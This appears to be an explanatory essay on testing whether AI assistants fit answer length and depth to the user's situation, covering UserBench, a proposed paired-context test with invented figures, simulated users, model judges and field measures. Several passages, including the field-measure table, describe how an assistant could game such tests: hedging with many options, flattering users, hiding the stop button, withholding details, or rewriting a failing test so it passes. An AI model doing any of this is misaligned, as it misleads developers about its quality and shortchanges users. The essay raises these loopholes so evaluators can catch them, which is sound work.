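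In this test, a "terse" reply gives the answer first, with at most one supporting point and no summary. A "detailed" reply includes at least two kinds of support, such as background and a caveat. These definitions describe depth as much as length, so a reply with one very long supporting point could count as terse.

### Answers that cover every possibility

An assistant can also score well by hedging. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 471 test scenarios in which GPT-4o plays a traveller who only hints at preferences. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. The assistant can ask questions, search for options and make recommendations.

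GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, and 0.71 when they could recommend several. The share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27 to 15 percent, so the higher score evidently came from covering more options rather than from understanding the traveller better. A long list could therefore do well in this test, although a single standard recommendation would do badly.

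A test of length could have the same loophole as UserBench, which does not test length itself. An assistant could put a one-line answer, a summary and a full explanation in the same reply, and a lenient judge might give it credit because one of them was the right length.

A second loophole is that the simulated traveller volunteers a preference when the assistant makes no progress for several turns. The small model Qwen3-8B learned 18 percent of the preferences this way and 11 percent by asking. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, uncovered only 26 percent by asking. Qian and colleagues report the two figures separately, so readers can tell a model that asks from one that waits.

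### A paired-context test

A better test of response sizing could combine paired scoring with a range of acceptable lengths. The design below is a new proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

Each test item presents the same request in two contexts, as the human experiment with the blanket did. For example, an engineer during an outage and a student on a programming course both ask "Why does my test fail?" about the same code. Their earlier messages reveal the situation, but neither person mentions length.

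To find out which lengths suit each person, the testers then recruit twelve engineers who have dealt with outages and twelve programming students. They write the best answer they can at each of six lengths, because cutting down one long answer, though easier, would make the short versions worse than they need to be. Each participant reads the answers in random order and marks each one as acceptable, too short or too long.

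| Length of answer | Engineers who accept it | Students who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 40 words | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 80 words | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 160 words | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 320 words | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 640 words | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

If a length counts as acceptable when at least eight of the twelve people accept it, the acceptable range is 40 to 80 words for engineers and 160 to 320 for students. These limits are approximate, because eight acceptances out of twelve are compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 35 to 90 percent. The testers should therefore also report how many people accept each length.

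People may be wrong about what helps them, so other participants should put the answers to use. Each engineer could get an answer of one length and be timed repairing a simulated outage, and each student could read an answer of one length and take a short quiz the next day. If the students who read 160 words do as well as those who read 320, the shorter answer is enough, even if people say they prefer the longer one.

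Now suppose four assistants answer both versions of the request.

| Assistant | Words for the engineer | Words for the student | Longer for the student? | Answers in range | Acceptances out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80 | 80 | No | 1 of 2 | 14 |
| Wordy | 160 | 640 | Yes | 0 of 2 | 10 |
| Cautious | 80 | 160 | Yes | 2 of 2 | 19 |
| Responsive | 40 | 320 | Yes | 2 of 2 | 23 |

The wordy assistant adjusts its length in the right direction but writes too much in both contexts, so fewer people accept its answers than the fixed assistant's. A test that scored only acceptance would rank it last and would not show that it had told the two situations apart. Halving the length of both answers would raise its acceptances from 10 to 21. The fixed assistant can't improve by changing its length, because 80 words is already the best single length for this item.

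That best single length is the right baseline, and the testers should choose it with full knowledge of the acceptance figures so that the default gets every advantage. An assistant's score can then be the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

score = (assistant's acceptances − best fixed length's acceptances) / (highest possible acceptances − best fixed length's acceptances)

The cautious assistant scores (19 − 14) / (23 − 14), or 56 percent, and the wordy assistant scores −44 percent. A score above zero means that adjusting to the context helped more than any fixed length could have.

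If the assistant remembers the user, the testers should use a different baseline, a pooled model that sees the request and the situation, because personal information added very little to the pooled model on the PRISM data. They would also need that user's own verdicts, since a panel of other engineers can't show whether the assistant has learned what is unusual about this one. Suppose the pooled model falls within the user's range for 280 of 400 answers and the assistant with memory does so for 292. That gain of three percentage points could easily be chance.

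### Control pairs, depth and effort

An assistant that changes the length of its answer at every small difference might also do well on these pairs. *Control pairs* catch this by making a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the engineer from Mark to Maria or adding "thanks in advance" to the message. In a harder control, the student's coursework includes a story about an outage that happened last year. If the answer shrinks from 320 words to 40, the assistant has reacted to the word "outage" rather than to the student's situation.

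A model's answers to the same prompt vary in length, so the testers should send each version about ten times and check whether the lengths differ more between the two versions than within each one. If repeated answers to Mark range from 36 to 46 words, an average of 90 for Maria would be cause for concern, but an average of 43 would be within the normal variation.

Length, depth and effort need separate scores. A program can measure length by counting words. Depth can be scored against a list of the points each participant needed. Engineers might list the cause and the line to change, while students might also want to know why the dates differ. A general essay on failing tests could be the right length but would score zero for depth because it would include none of these points.

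To judge effort, the testers should read the log of what the assistant did, because a reply can mention a test run that never happened. They can ask the engineers how long they would wait and which checks they would expect. A correct 40-word reply would pass if it arrived after one test run and 20 seconds, but it would fail on effort if it took eight minutes, even though its length and depth would be just as good.

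Replies that put the answer first and the detail below it complicate the scoring. Ten of the twelve engineers might accept 320 words if the first 40 contain everything they need. The testers should show participants some replies like this. If both groups accept the same one, an assistant can serve them equally well without knowing who is asking, so the item no longer tests inference. It would still help in choosing a good default.

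### Simulated users and model judges

A test with 100 pairs and 24 people for each pair would take 200 hours of participants' time at five minutes per person, not counting the outage exercise and the quiz. This is why CUPID, LikeBench, UserBench and the memory test all use simulated users. Simulation saves money, but the results are valid only if the simulated preferences match those of real people in the same situation.

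Simulated users can sound human and still produce different test results from real people. Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, gave simulated customers detailed profiles and information about the company's products. Two annotators rated the customers' messages 2.58 out of 3 for human-likeness, compared with 2.90 for messages from real people. In conversations with a sales assistant, the simulated customers exposed an average of 38.6 distinct errors, while real people exposed 14.0.

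Finding more errors helps a developer who wants to fix them. It also suggests that simulated customers behave differently from real ones, so their conversations may be a poor guide to how often real customers run into a problem. Neither result shows whether a simulated customer would find a 300-word answer too long when a real one would.

The acceptance table can be used to check simulated users against real ones. Suppose six of twelve simulated engineers accept the 320-word answer during an outage, when only one of twelve real engineers did. The simulated engineers would be too patient, perhaps because a language model doesn't experience reading as a delay. A developer could instruct them to act more hurried, but should then check them on requests not used in the adjustment. The simulated engineers should also rank assistants in the same order as people do, since developers mostly use such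 tests to choose between versions.

An assistant trained with one simulator may learn to score well with that particular simulator. Testing it with a different one makes this easier to detect, and testers can hold back some human results for a final check.

A similar problem arises when one model both plays the user and grades the replies, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in a study by Li and colleagues. In a sample of 418 conversations, Gemini's grades correlated at 0.85 with the ratings it gave as the user. Claude Sonnet 5's grades correlated with those ratings at only 0.71, so some of the original agreement probably came from using the same model twice.

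Model judges are more trustworthy when their task is narrow. In the paired-context test, a program measures length and the log records effort, so the judge only has to decide whether an answer contains each point on the depth list. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o for a similar matching task and compared its decisions with people's on 230 examples. Agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

Shea and colleagues gave their judge the broader task of scoring each reply for verbosity and four other qualities. Experts found a real error in 47 of 50 low-scoring replies and in four of 50 high-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the judge could find faulty replies, but it doesn't show that it could recognise a reply of the wrong length, because the figures combine all five qualities.

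Testers can check for length bias by adding irrelevant sentences to an answer and seeing whether its depth score changes. An assistant can also satisfy a list of points by mentioning them all in one sentence without explaining any. The students' quiz results would reveal this, because an answer that only names the server's clock doesn't teach anyone why the dates differ.

### Evidence from real use

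Developers can also measure what people do after an answer. These *field measures* come from real situations, which no panel or simulator fully reproduces, but an assistant can score better on most of them without getting better at judging what people want.

| Field measure | What improvement might mean | How to improve it without better inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests for more detail | Answers contain what people need | Make every answer longer |
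| Fewer requests for shorter answers | Answers contain less surplus text | Make every answer shorter |
| Longer conversations | People find it worthwhile to continue | Hold back details so that people have to ask |
| Higher ratings | Answers suit people better | Flatter people or sound more confident |
| Fewer interruptions while the assistant is reasoning | The wait seems worthwhile | Make the stop button harder to find |
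| More tasks completed | Answers help people succeed | Change the task, for example by rewriting the failing test so that it passes |

Counting requests for longer and shorter answers together doesn't solve the problem, because people react more often when something is missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 300 were too long and 100 were too short, and these drew 45 complaints. If the developer lengthens every answer, so that 450 are too long and 20 are too short, complaints fall to about 29 at the same rates, even though the number of answers with the wrong length rises from 400 to 470.

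A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence. The assistant first records its guess about whether each user wants a short or a long answer, and then a program chooses the length at random. The developer could count a conversation as successful if the user solves the problem and doesn't return with the same question the next day. With invented figures, the success rates might be:

| Assistant's guess | Short answer | Long answer |
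|---|---|---|
| User wants a short answer | 82% | 76% |
| User wants a long answer | 61% | 74% |

Each group does better with the length the assistant guessed, which would not happen if the guesses contained no information. If the groups are equally large, following the guesses would succeed 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for always giving long answers and about 72 percent for always giving short ones. The inference therefore improves on the best fixed length by three percentage points. If long answers did better in both groups, the developer could drop the inference and give everyone a long answer.

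A direct comparison between following the guesses and always giving long answers would need more than 3,000 conversations under each policy to detect a three-point gain. The experiment would also give some people an answer that the assistant expects to suit them less, so it should vary only the amount of explanation and never remove a necessary warning.

The developer should decide what counts as success before seeing the results. If two versions are equally good and the developer compares them on five independent measures, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one measure will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold.
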